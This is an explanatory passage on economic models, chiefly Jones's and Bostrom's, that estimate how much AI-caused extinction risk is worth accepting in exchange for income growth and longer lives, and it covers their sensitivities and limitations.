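As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more, so they should eventually stop. When they should stop depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists usually measure with a number, γ. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility, where γ is 1), they should continue for 40 years. They would then be 55 times as rich, after taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, with a γ of 2, they should stop after four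 and a half years, with 57% more to spend and a total extinction risk of 4%.

Jones then supposes that people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI, and that it might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest risk worth taking is:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, with half the death rate | Infinite income, with no change in the death rate |
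|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income is worth only a small risk, because money can improve a life only so much. The value of longer life has no such limit in the model. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies, so a large enough fall in one risk can offset a rise in the other. Under Bostrom's simple condition, doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk. Jones's effective discount rate of 1% reduces this to 25%, and economic growth then raises it by a few percentage points.

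In this model, giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite income but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That increase assumes that people who reject the AI never get the longer lives another way. If they could develop the same medicine safely a century later, distant generations would lose almost nothing by the delay, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing at all.

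Other economists' assumptions lead to far lower limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that advanced AI raises growth to 30% a year and that γ is 1.5. With a discount rate of 3%, developing advanced AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If the danger instead continues and rises as people get richer, developing it is never worthwhile. Reasonable-looking models disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, so a regulator could not safely adopt any one of these percentages as a standard.

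Jones points out that his model may be too permissive because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse. Bostrom's condition has the same feature. It implies that killing half of humanity to give the other half 1,400 years each would be very much worth doing, which hardly anyone would accept.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. He notes that it may be best to delay until people can't reduce the risk any further, and only then decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If so, even a developer who would accept a risk of 25% or 30% isn't justified in skipping a six-month test that would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, because an average person has only about a 1.25% chance of dying during those six months.
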